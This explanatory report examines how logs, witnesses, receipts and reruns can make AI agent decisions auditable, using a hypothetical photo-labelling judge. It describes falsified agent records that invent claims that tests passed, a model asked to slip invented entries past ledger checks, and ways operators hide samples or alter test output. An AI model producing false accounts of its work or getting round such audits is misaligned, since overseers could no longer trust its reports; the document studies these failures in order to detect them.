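Browsers press certificate authorities to use these logs. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends its details to several logs, and each returns a signed promise to add it. The authority normally puts the promises inside the certificate. Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, Chrome rejects a certificate unless it carries promises from two logs, or three if it is valid for more than 180 days. The promises must come from at least two different operators, and at least one of the logs must still be in good standing. In March 2023, browsers were rejecting more than 150,000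 certificates issued in a single week, according to SSLMate's *Why Your Website Is Failing With ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED (March 2023 Edition)* (2023).

A promise is weaker than an inclusion proof because the operators of two logs could collude, promising to add a certificate and then hiding it. The security company Hardenize describes the remedy as auditing, which means checking whether the logs contain the certificates people encounter on the web. Browsers don't require witness signatures, but according to Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, Google's monitoring tests whether each log looks the same from every point of view. SSLMate, which sells monitoring, reads every log that Apple or Chrome accepts and reports faults to Apple and Chrome.

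### When the log fails

Andrew Ayer, who founded SSLMate, has counted 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025. Sixteen were fatal, meaning that the log had to close. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, sorts them like this:

| What went wrong | Cases | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| The log never added a certificate it had promised to add | 6 | 6 |
| The log added certificates after its deadline | 5 | 0 |
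| An outage lasted several days | 5 | 3 |
| The log signed contradictory tree heads | 4 | 4 |
| Lost data, a contradictory entry, a compromised key | 1 each | 3 |

All four cases of contradictory tree heads came from mistakes, although a split view would leave the same evidence. In 2016 an operator reused a real log's key for a test log. In 2017 an operator botched a database recovery, and in 2020 another pointed a test log at production data and ruined two logs at once. Ayer attributes only one of the 23 failures to a security compromise and none to a dishonest operator, though the causes of four are unknown. Anyone who runs witnesses for a log of rulings should expect most alarms to come from accidents.

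Chrome treats nearly every log incident as intentional because it cannot tell accidental misbehaviour from intentional misbehaviour, as O'Brien (2020) wrote for the Chrome team in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*. In May 2020, attackers may have obtained the signing key of a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert through a flaw in its server-management software. Chrome retired the log, but certificates that relied on it kept working because each also had a promise from another log.

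That case also raised the problem of dating a key theft. The possible theft was on 2 May, but Chrome still accepted promises that the log had dated up to the start of 4 May. When a participant asked about the gap, O'Brien answered that an earlier cut-off would have broken certificates without protecting anyone, since every certificate also needed a promise from a log in good standing. The second log made the exact hour of the theft unimportant, so the photo judge's operator would be worse off with a single log.

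A log can also fail with nobody at fault. In June 2021 Google's monitoring found a flipped bit in one stored hash of another DigiCert log, which held more than 65 million entries. Faulty hardware or even a cosmic ray can cause such an error (O'Brien, 2021, *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*). Repairing the log would have meant finding an entry that matched the damaged hash, which isn't feasible, so Chrome retired that log too.

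Six of the 23 failures were broken promises, and five more were late additions. Operators of certificate logs promise to add entries later so that certificate authorities don't have to wait, and they conventionally have 24 hours to do it. Let's Encrypt (2025), a large certificate authority, reports that important logs have missed that deadline several times. Ayer recommends that a log return nothing until it has signed and stored a tree head that covers the new entry. Ayer estimates that this change, together with simpler storage and software that tolerates configuration mistakes, would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. A log of rulings doesn't need promises, because the escrow service can wait a few seconds for a proof before it moves $200.

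Web certificates may come to rely on witnesses too. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) announces a programme to make certificates safe against quantum computers. Quantum-safe signatures are larger and would slow down connections. *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)* describes a design in which each authority keeps its own log of the certificates it issues, and outside parties countersign the log's tree heads, replacing today's separate logs. The photo judge's operator could likewise keep its own log and have outside parties countersign the tree heads.

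### When nobody reads the log

Cloudflare runs 1.1.1.1, a public service that translates website names into internet addresses. Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said they were for internal tests and that someone had entered the wrong addresses. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but it could not verify Fina's statement that the private keys had been destroyed.

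The logs made the certificates public as intended, but nobody raised the alarm publicly until 1 September 2025, more than eighteen months after the first one was issued. Cloudflare operates logs and sells a service that alerts customers to unexpected certificates. It gives three reasons for missing these. Its alert system ignored certificates for IP addresses, the filters were too poor for staff to keep up with the volume, and the alerts were so noisy that the company had not turned them on for all its own domains.

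People wrote to Cloudflare's vulnerability programme on 2 and 3 September, but staff misclassified both reports. A message to a public mailing list reached the right team on 3 September. Cloudflare declared an incident at 12:08 that day and by 12:23 had listed nine of the certificates, using a search that nobody had made for eighteen months.

Cloudflare was also lucky that Fina had logged the certificates at all. Microsoft trusts Fina by default, though Chrome, Apple, Mozilla and Android do not, and most software that looks up website names does not require certificates to be logged. If Fina had left the certificates out of the logs, that software would still have accepted them wherever it trusted Fina. Chrome has since begun requiring the authorities it trusts to log every certificate, from 15 June 2026 according to DigiCert, but the rule does not cover Fina because Chrome does not trust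 it by default.

### Software and agent actions

Sigstore, a Linux Foundation project for signing software, applies the same design to program releases. Its public log, Rekor, records each signature and the signer's identity. An installer can refuse a release that has no entry, and a developer who watches Rekor can spot a signature that someone else made in the developer's name. Zerebecki (2021), in *Transparency*, a reader comment on the Linux news site LWN, pointed out that the log software beneath Sigstore did not yet protect against a split view. Transparency.dev later listed Sigstore among the logs that an early witness network covered. Witnessing protects users only if their installers require the witness signatures.

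Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) is a working group of the IETF, which writes internet standards. Its architecture, set out in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, became a standard in June 2026. An issuer signs a statement about something such as a software release, a shipment or a refund ruling. A transparency service checks the statement against its admission rules, adds it to a log and returns a receipt, which a third party can check later without asking the issuer.

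IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* lists 39 related drafts as of late November 2026, 15 of them with "agent" in the title. One of the 15 is a notice that its author has given up. The working group has adopted none of them. Anyone can submit a draft, so the number shows interest among people who work on AI agents, not agreement. The group's own programming interface is with the editors who prepare standards for publication. According to the IETF agenda, the group set aside 23 minutes of its July meeting to discuss its future.

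In one of these drafts, *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the agent's operator signs a record for each important action, including any decision that materially affects a person's rights or interests, which would cover the photo ruling. The record contains hashes of the input and the outcome, a sequence number and a link to the previous record. The operator registers it with an "evidence custodian", an independent organisation with no financial stake in the agent's behaviour. The custodian must reject any record that breaks the chain. The April version specifies P-256 signatures, which are on the National Security Agency's December list of algorithms to look for.

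Emirdag's draft requires the custodian not to show different histories to different people, but its table of roles includes no witness to check this and no monitor to read the entries. The seller would have to trust the custodian instead of the judge's operator. That is an improvement if the custodian is independent, but the seller would still be relying on a single organisation.

A similar gap exists outside SCITT. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) seals whole agent runs with a signature, a timestamp and a Merkle log, and exports evidence designed for outsiders to check with standard tools. No independent verifier has tried this yet.

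### Who would read a log of rulings

A website owner can read certificate logs and treat any certificate it didn't order as suspect. Similarly, the seller in the photo case can look for a ruling on a job it never took or for two rulings on the same job. It can't tell from the log whether 186 should have been 190.

A monitor who reads all the rulings can find patterns that no single seller can. If one buyer gets refunds on 60 jobs in 100 and other buyers with similar work get them on 30, the judge may be favouring that buyer. Scores that bunch just below 190 would also be worth checking. This works only if the monitor can read the entries, and an operator who publishes only commitments gives the monitor a list of random-looking numbers. A workable compromise might be to publish the job number, date, sample size, score and outcome, and commit to the rest. Sellers may object even to that, since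 a competitor could use it to work out how often they fail.

It is less clear who would read the log. A seller with $200 at stake won't check it every week, though a paid service could do so for thousands of sellers, as SSLMate does for websites. The marketplace has the staff and the access, but it chose the judge and may not want to find fault with it. An insurer that covered wrong refunds would have a better reason to check, if one existed. Researchers and regulators might read a sample after a scandal.

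The escrow service could force the operator to log its rulings, much as browsers do with certificates, by releasing or refunding money only on a ruling that comes with an inclusion proof and five of the seven witness signatures. Somebody also has to read the log, since Fina's certificates were logged too. The escrow service could send each entry to both parties and hold the money for a few days so they have time to read it, and the terms could name a monitor to be paid from the fee. The terms should also name a person who has to answer reports, since Cloudflare's staff misfiled two reports.

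## Who writes the record, and how omissions are found

Witnesses and monitors can only check entries that reached the log. If the photo judge's operator drew a favourable first sample and never logged it, seven honest witnesses would still sign the tree head.

A crash can leave a sealed log incomplete. In an example in *No Decision Without a Record*, an agent asks to refund $450. The software that checks its tool calls allows the refund and the agent pays, but the database then crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes. When it restarts, the hash chain is shorter but still verifies. In the paper's experiments, when the database confirmed writes before they were on disk, crashes erased seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each of five runs, and every chain still verified. With a safer setting that made the software write each decision to disk before answering,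 no client received a decision that was missing from the chain in 70 runs covering 13 kinds of fault and 155,946 requests. At low load, that write took about 45% of the server's time per decision.

The seven losses were found only because the test clients kept their own list of the answers they received. The list also showed that 287 recorded decisions never reached a client and 4,548 arrived after the client's two-second deadline. A recorded approval therefore does not prove that the action ran. In these tests, the operator was assumed to be honest and to want a complete log.

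### When the harness is the only writer

Dai and colleagues audited sixteen open-source agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that someone could verify without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one. Three kept an append-only log that the framework itself wrote, one of them with a checksum, and the other thirteen kept nothing similar.

An AI model made these judgments from the source code and had to quote a file and line for each one. A second model, from another company, agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave the other one partial credit. Human checkers reviewed different questions in the same audit and agreed with the first model on 26 of 33 answers. The researchers had required 27, so they made no claims about those questions. The audit left out products whose source code is not public, such as Claude Code.

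A checksum that the framework computes itself doesn't help, as the 28 falsified aider records showed. Of these, 14 lacked the model's first reply, and 14 ended with an invented paragraph claiming that the whole test suite had passed.

Harnesses also drop entries by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran unmodified SWE-agent 28 times with GPT-5.5, and in 19 of those runs the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made. Of 412 calls, 37 were missing: 21 because the model had sent several at once, 14 because they contained an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and two for unknown reasons. Among 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

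If a judge model sent two contradictory rulings in one reply, a harness could discard both and log only the next ruling, and the run would still look orderly in the record.

### What careful readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether someone reading a record closely, as a complaints handler might, could spot a gap. They ran fourteen short coding tasks twice on each of five harnesses, took 115 of the resulting records, and used a script to make an altered copy of each, with one entry removed, rewritten or invented. They fixed the script five times, until Claude Sonnet 5 could barely beat chance at picking the altered version when it saw both side by side. Readers then saw one record at a time and judged whether it had been altered.

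| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged | Removals flagged | Inventions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 83% | 93% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% | 35% | 46% |

Gemini's 85% detection rate is of limited use because Gemini also flagged two in five clean records. If someone had altered one record in twenty, then at these rates about a third of the records Sonnet flagged would be altered, but only about a tenth of those Gemini flagged.

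Every reader caught inventions more often than removals. The researchers also asked two of the models whether the aider records, both falsified and honest, were faithful accounts. Sonnet flagged as doubtful all 14 records with an invented paragraph, which reported a test run with no output in the record. It flagged only 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, compared with 5 of the 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of the 14 honest ones. The samples are small, but neither model seems able to tell a record with an omission from an honest one.

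The models named the fault in the code in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the record, and in at most 17% when they had only the final code. They were much worse at judging what their evidence rested on. Sonnet rated 87% of its citations as resting on something other than the agent's own words, but a mechanical check found that 69% did. Gemini rated 96% of its citations this way, and the check found 41%. A complaints handler who relied on such a model could reach the right conclusion without knowing how much of it rested on the account of the party under review.

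### Comparing two accounts in both directions

A harness can leave anything out of its log, but it has to send requests to a model and act on a computer. Dai and colleagues put a recorder at each of those points, outside the harness's control. One logged every request to the model and every reply, and the other logged every process that started and every file that changed. A script compares the combined ledger with the harness's log.

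The script has to compare the ledger and the record in both directions. Searching the record for each ledger item finds omissions, and searching the ledger for each record item finds invented or rewritten entries. On the 28 falsified aider records, the first search found all 14 missing replies but none of the invented paragraphs, and the second found all the invented paragraphs but none of the missing replies. The script also needs a list of exemptions, because harnesses legitimately write some text that never passes through the model.

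| Test | Altered records caught | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New records from five harnesses, with some exemptions added after reading them | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses with GPT-5.5, all rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, run later under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The false-alarm figure in the top row is too low. With only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, the script would have flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. Most of the extra alarms concerned a run's last tool output, which the harness records but never sends back to the model. The tests with fixed rules are better evidence. In those tests, the comparison reported missing entries in 15 of the 84 clean records, but SWE-agent really had dropped those calls. The rules were also strict enough to raise alarms, since they flagged all 199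 clean records that the researchers checked against the ledger of a different run.

The researchers then gave a model the rules and asked it, in each of 100 attempts, to add one invented entry that the rules would not catch. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. All 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record succeeded, because the rules checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence, not how many times. A one-line repair, made halfway through, caught all 50 attempts in the second half, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

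A harness can also falsify the output that both the model and the record receive. In 14 runs, added software was set to change a failed test's output to a pass before it reached either one, and a test failed in 11 of those runs. The log of model traffic contained the false pass, but the log of processes still held the test's exit code, the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded. Checking the exit code exposed all 11 falsified results and raised no alarm in 14 control runs.

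These results come from a sandbox that the researchers controlled, with coding tasks lasting at most seven minutes. In the main test with fixed rules, the harness could reach the outside world only through the logging proxy. A deployed agent with another network route could act without leaving a record in the ledger. For a run's final tool output, the ledger holds only the exit code, so a harness could alter the text undetected. The operator who runs the sandbox could also rewrite the ledger. To check for this, the researchers fetched the model provider's copies of all 708 calls in the main test, and every one matched the ledger exactly.

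### When records can support a general claim

Companies often make broader claims about their agents, such as "a person approves every external e-mail". Zhao allows three verdicts on such a claim. It is contradicted if the records establish even one violation. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action it covers, and all of those actions complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

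Zhao applies these verdicts to the e-mail example from the first section. The firm's policy requires a grant for every e-mail with an attachment that the agent sends outside the firm. A grant is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the e-mail. The claim is that every such e-mail in March complied. The agent, the authorization server that issues grants, and the mail gateway that every outgoing e-mail passes through each keep a separate log.

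| Evidence | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A. The agent's settings, which include an approval step | Claim undecidable | Settings show what the agent could do, not what it sent |
| B. One e-mail on which all three logs agree | That e-mail complied | The other e-mails in March still need checking |
| C. A delivery, a confirmation in the agent's chat window, and no grant in a complete server log | Claim contradicted | A click in the agent's own interface is not a grant |
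| D. An e-mail with no grant reference, and a lost server log for that hour | Undecidable for that e-mail | Someone may have approved a grant |
| E. A signed agent log that lists three e-mails and a gateway log that lists four | Undecidable for the extra e-mail | The account is shared, so a person may have sent it |

The agent's log in state E passes every cryptographic check. Only the gateway's list reveals the extra e-mail.

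Zhao proves that this problem is general. Suppose an auditor sees only the agent's log, which lists two e-mails, a and b, both with valid grants. In Zhao's model, the company may leave actions out of its log but never invents them, so two histories fit. If the agent sent only a and b, the claim that every e-mail had a valid grant is true. If it also sent c without a grant, the claim is false. The auditor reads the same log either way and so must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if c exists, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it doesn't, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Signing the log or giving an outsider a checkpoint of its entries doesn't help, because the entries for a and b are identical in both histories.

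Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence than supporting it, because support requires evidence about the whole month, while a single e-mail can contradict it. If the gateway recorded that the agent sent c, and a complete grant log holds no grant for it, then the claim is false in every history that fits those records, whatever other records are missing. In the photo case, the operator's log alone could never support the claim that the judge drew only one sample, but one reliable outside record of another sample would refute it.

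The proof depends on who counts as independent. In the example, the gateway and the authorization server belong to the same firm as the agent, though other teams run them. That separation may satisfy the firm's internal auditor, but a client whose documents went to a newspaper has less reason to accept it. The assumption that a company never invents actions may not always hold either. Few firms would invent a violation of their own policy, but one might do so to blame a supplier's agent.

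The conditions Zhao proves are necessary but not sufficient. If the agent can send mail by a route that avoids the gateway, the gateway's log won't support the claim either. The independent record also has to contain enough detail. Nian and colleagues distinguish coverage (whether an action appears in the record) from fidelity (whether enough fields survive to reconstruct it). A gateway that logged only "e-mail sent" would show that c existed, but the auditor could not match it to a grant. Zhao has not yet tested how well auditors perform using the method.

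### Receipts from the services an agent calls

When an agent deals with many companies, no single gateway handles everything it does, but each company could write a receipt for the calls it receives.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the agent's runtime, the software that executes its tool calls, signs a receipt for each call. If the model reports that a search returned five results and the receipt records three, the system detects the mismatch. It can also detect calls that the model made up or left out of its account. This is useful against a model's mistakes, but Figuera points out that the runtime is on the operator's side, so the receipts give no protection against a dishonest operator.

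In Sello, Figuera's scheme, the called service signs instead. Suppose the buyer's agent calls the escrow service to deposit the $200.

1. The agent presents an authorization token that contains the buyer's public encryption key. The token issuer's signature covers the key, so a compromised agent cannot substitute another.
2. The escrow service checks the token, then accepts or refuses the payment.
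3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
4. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the buyer can read it, and signs it with its own key.
5. The service sends the receipt to a public log named in the token, which returns an inclusion proof.
6. The buyer later asks the log for receipts that match the token's hash, checks the proofs and signatures, and decrypts the receipts.

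The agent and its operator never hold the service's signing key, so they cannot forge a receipt. Each receipt is 467 bytes. On a laptop, the median time was 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one, not counting the time to send it to a real log. Because the receipt contains only hashes of the input and output, a buyer who wants to know exactly what the agent asked for has to get the text elsewhere and compare its hash.

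The buyer could compare the receipts with the agent's own log. A logged call with no receipt may be invented, and a receipt with no log entry shows an omission. Figuera suggests this check but has not built it.

Sello does not yet solve what Figuera calls suppression. If the agent avoids every service that issues receipts, the public log is empty, just as if the agent had done nothing. Figuera tentatively suggests that chosen services send regular "heartbeat" receipts whether or not the agent calls them, so that a missing heartbeat would be a warning. But the operator could block that traffic too, and even heartbeats that got through would not reveal calls to services outside the scheme.

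A service can also collude with the operator and sign a receipt for something that never happened. If a real deal would have involved several companies, receipts from all of them are harder to fake than one, and a lone receipt is suspicious. Figuera offers this check as a practical safeguard, not a proof. It is weak in a small deal, where the escrow service may be the only company besides the buyer and seller.

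The log's operator can also withhold receipts. If twenty receipts match the token and the log returns ten, all ten will verify. The buyer could download and search the whole log, or require services to send each receipt to several logs. A log could instead sign a statement that its answer was complete, which would at least give the buyer evidence against it if a missing receipt turned up. The current version of Sello requires none of these.

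The larger obstacle is adoption, which Figuera put at zero in May 2026. A service that issues receipts has to do extra work and creates evidence that a customer might use against it. Figuera suggests that laws could require receipts, customers might pay more for services that issue them, or payment systems could refuse to settle without them. The last option seems the most promising in the photo case, because the escrow service already controls the money and could require a receipt for the seller's file before starting the job. Payment protocols for shopping agents already include their own receipts.

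### Choosing the second writer

Most of the rival designs that Figuera reviews put the signing key on the operator's side. In Agent Receipts the agent's platform signs, and in the Agent Passport System the agent itself does. Pipelock signs with a separate program that runs beside the agent, but the operator runs that program too. An independent signer is only on the project's roadmap. AgentROA, an IETF draft, has the operator's gateway sign receipts that are meant for a public log. The log would make receipts hard to change later, but the operator could still leave out an action before signing.

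Signet is closer to Sello because, since version 0.4, the server an agent calls has signed its responses with its own key. Figuera's comparison table still marks Signet as lacking signatures from the called service, which doesn't match the paper's own description of Signet. Sello's advantages over Signet are probably its public log and separate encryption key.

| Who writes the record | What the writer can see | What it can miss or hide | Whom a reader has to trust |
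|---|---|---|---|
| The agent or its harness | Everything that passes through the harness | Anything it fails to save | The operator |
| The operator's gateway | Every call sent through the gateway | Calls by another route, and whether an allowed call ran | The operator, or the team that runs the gateway |
| The called service | The requests it received and its own answers | Everything the agent did elsewhere | The service |
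| The model provider | The requests sent to the model and its replies | What the harness did with the replies | The provider |

No writer in the table sees everything, so the best record to check depends on the dispute. If the seller thinks someone changed 196 to 186 after the ruling, the model provider's stored copy of the judge's replies would settle it. If the seller thinks the operator swapped the file of labels, a receipt for the file's hash would help, as would any labels in the prompts that the provider stored. The escrow service's records are the obvious place to check whether the $200 went back to the buyer.

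The model provider is an attractive second writer because it already has the data and usually has no stake in a $200 refund, though it does have one if the complaint is that the model did the job badly. Its copies may also be incomplete or hard to get. Dai and colleagues retrieved copies of only 192 of 268 calls from one harness that streams its requests, and 234 of 316 from another. They fetched the copies for their main test within 24 hours, using the identifiers of calls they had made themselves. A seller wouldn't have those identifiers and would need the operator or the provider to cooperate. The terms of the deal could require the operator to deposit the provider's copies with the escrow service as soon as the ruling is made.

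### Estimating how much no log recorded

Sometimes several records exist and none is complete. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, borrows a method that biologists use to count animals they can't all catch. Suppose an agent's activity logs contain 80 actions, the final state of the system shows traces of 60, and 48 appear in both. The logs recorded 48 of the 60 actions that left traces, or 80%. If they also recorded 80% of all actions, there were 100 in total. The two sources contain 92 different actions, so about eight are missing from both.

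Theodoro tested the method by replaying recorded agent sessions and cutting off the programs that deliver the logs for 15 to 45 seconds. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions reached none of the records. The 95% interval around the estimate contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 of the 300 planned runs failed checks that Theodoro had set beforehand, mostly because the laptop slept or ran on battery. Counting those runs as misses gives 269 of 300, which is too close to the 90% target to show that the method met it.

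Without the final state of the system, the interval contained the true total in only 10 of the 277 runs. The outage had affected both kinds of activity log at once, so their agreement was little evidence of what both had lost. The final state was useful because it does not depend on the programs that deliver the logs, although it misses actions that a later action undid or overwrote.

The method can also fail without any warning in its output. In a simulation, Theodoro raised the loss rate by a fifth for actions that leave no trace in the final state, and the interval then contained the true total only 19% of the time. The method also has trouble when an agent runs many actions in one script and the logs record the script as a single call. Auditors have to check the system's design before relying on the estimate.

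The method can't handle the kind of selective loss that occurs when an operator hides one embarrassing ruling. It is better suited to crashes and outages, and even then it gives the auditor a count of missing actions without identifying them.

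## Recording how a model reached its decision

The log entry for each of the photo judge's rulings has to contain enough for someone to work through the decision again months later, when the operator has probably changed its software and may have changed the model too. Without that detail, even a complete log of rulings is little use for reviewing them.

### What to store

For the photo ruling, the operator would need to keep eight things.

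| Item | In the photo case | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input | The 200 photos as the model received them, with the seller's label for each | Whether the judge saw a different file, or a blurrier one |
| Instructions | The full prompt, including any text the harness added | Whether anyone told the judge to be strict |
| Policy version | The terms and the definition of "truck" on that day | Whether the definition changed after delivery |
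| Model version | The provider's exact, dated name for the model | Whether the operator used a cheaper model |
| Sampling settings | The temperature, the random seed and any limits on the reply | Whether a rerun is a fair test |
| Tool results | The output of any program the judge called, such as a calculator | Whether a wrong figure came from the tool |
| Output | The model's raw reply on each photo | Whether the harness misread an answer |
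| Human edits | The model's draft, the final ruling, and who changed what and when | Whether a person or the model decided |

The input is easy to record incorrectly. If the harness shrinks each photo before sending it, the files on the marketplace's server differ from the ones the judge received. The raw reply matters too, because the harness's log can leave out part of the answer. A judge might answer "car, or possibly a pickup", and a harness that searches the reply for the word "truck" would log only a mismatch.

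Operators can store only what reaches them. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that a provider may add a hidden prompt, withhold the model's reasoning, or answer from a cache of earlier replies. Operators should at least mark these items as unknown.

NovaFabric, which seals whole agent runs, has a format that covers most of this list. It defines fifteen types of item, including model calls, tool calls, human approvals and the software versions in use. In tests by Seyedkazemi Ardebili, it recorded every expected model call and tool call, but only about 65% of all the evidence the test scenarios called for, because it does not yet capture some kinds of event. It also drops events when overloaded, to avoid slowing the agent down.

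### Why a rerun may disagree

One way to review a ruling is to send the model the same input again. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness affects the choice. At temperature zero the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same input should give the same text.

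A model run at temperature zero often gives different replies to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) describes an experiment in which the open model Qwen3-235B received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

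Rounding can make a model respond differently to the same request. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds up the numbers. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. The difference rarely matters, but when two tokens are nearly tied it can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

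Other researchers have found the same effect. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes thousands of fixed-seed queries to OpenAI's service, whose replies occasionally diverged at a small number of token positions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that people who use models as judges rely on temperature-zero output being reproducible, but that it can vary enough to invalidate a benchmark.

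For the photo judge, a rerun would probably agree on most of the 200 photos, because a clear picture of a bus leaves no near-tie. Most changes should be in the disputed photos of pickups and blurred vans, so a reviewer would learn more from rerunning each of those twenty times than from rerunning the whole sample once. If all twenty reruns return "car", the original finding was at least typical of that judge. If they split eleven to nine, the judge could almost as easily have made the other finding. A judge that writes a long chain of reasoning before each finding has more places to diverge than one that gives a one-word answer. Reruns can't establish what the judge answered on the day, so the reviewer needs the stored reply for that.

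Operators can eliminate the variation, but doing so slows the model down. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the arithmetic routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, and all 1,000 replies were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten version took 42 seconds instead of 26. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, later cut the overhead from about 62% to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) argues for switching determinism on only for requests that need it, such as safety audits. Contested rulings also seem like good candidates, but the operator has to switch it on before knowing which rulings anyone will contest.

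Seyedkazemi Ardebili separates four kinds of replay. Exact replay runs the same weights, software and data again, and does not start if any of them is missing. Even then, the output matches byte for byte only if the original run was deterministic. Mocked replay calls no model and feeds the stored replies back into the operator's software, which would show whether the judge's 200 replies add up to 186. It works poorly with tools because it still calls them live, and only two of ten test workloads that used tools finished. Semantic replay runs the job again on the same model or a different one and compares the answers by meaning. Forensic replay runs nothing and lays out the stored steps for a person to read.

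### Drawing samples until the score suits

The seller may not mind small variations between runs, but will mind if the operator ran the judge several times and reported the worst result. Suppose the labels are in fact 95% accurate. In a very large batch, the chance that a random sample of 200 shows 93% or less is

```
p = sum over k ≥ 14 of C(200, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(200−k) ≈ 0.13
```

where k is the number of errors in the sample. An operator who secretly draws five fresh samples gets at least one such score with probability 1 − 0.87^5, or about half the time. The chances are a little lower in the photo case because a sample of 200 takes in a fifth of the batch. But the operator doesn't need a score as low as 93%, since any score below 95% brings a refund.

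| Fresh samples drawn | 93% or less at least once, very large batch | 93% or less at least once, batch of 1,000 | Refund at least once, batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 10% | 42% |
| 2 | 24% | 20% | 66% |
| 5 | 50% | 43% | 93% |
| 10 | 75% | 67% | over 99% |

An operator who favours the buyer can nearly always reach a refund decision against a seller who met the terms exactly, without altering any of the findings.

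An operator that commits to a list of photos before delivery could still fill it with pickups and blurred vans, or tell the seller which photos to take care over. It is safer to let all the parties choose the sample together:

1. The seller's agent delivers the labels, and the escrow service records the file's hash.
2. The buyer, the seller and the operator each send the escrow service a commitment to a random number.
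3. All three open their commitments, and the escrow service hashes the three numbers together with the job number to get a seed.
4. The escrow service hashes the seed with each photo's number. The 200 photos with the lowest results are the sample.

Anyone can repeat the last two steps and get the same 200 photos. If at least one party picked its number at random, the others could not have steered the result. The terms need to penalize a party that sees the other numbers and then refuses to reveal the number it committed to. An operator with a good reason to draw a second sample can log both samples and base the ruling on their combined score.

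Even with a fixed sample, the operator could send the 200 photos to the model five times and keep the harshest set of replies. To prevent this, someone has to count the calls. Each request could carry the job number, the photo number and an attempt number, and the terms could require the operator to use the first complete reply for each photo. If the provider bills the job to a separate account, or the escrow service relays the requests, the log can be compared with an outside total. If that total is 203 calls for 200 photos, the log should include an explanation for three retries.

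The operator could still rehearse the job on another account. This would not let it change the sample or the first official reply, but if it learned that the result would be unwelcome, it could abandon the official job and blame a fault. Every job opened should therefore end in a ruling or a logged failure, and a monitor should check whether the failures favour one side.

### Checking which model answered

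The operator's record may name the model that was supposed to run when a different one ran, even if nobody meant to cheat. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2, in which some matched a reference version only 61% to 72% of the time on rough measures of how they called tools. It also cites a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so that some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

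Karvonen and colleagues' own method relies on the random seed. Common serving software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The seed fixes the random numbers, so a checker who has the model's weights (the numbers that define it), the prompt and the seed can recompute the totals. If the provider's token doesn't have the highest total, the gap between its total and the highest one measures how suspicious the token is. With an honest provider, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. When the provider used a copy of the model compressed to 4 bits per weight, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish it from the original almost perfectly. Smaller changes are harder to catch. On one model, the effect of raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was hard to distinguish from the normal differences between two types of chip.

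Other methods have the provider send a fingerprint of the numbers inside the model as it works. A fingerprint can expose the 4-bit copy after two tokens. But as Karvonen and colleagues explain, it shows only that the text and the internal numbers are consistent. A provider could write any text, run it through the model and send the genuine fingerprint, so the check can't establish whether the model made the ruling or an employee typed "refund" by hand.

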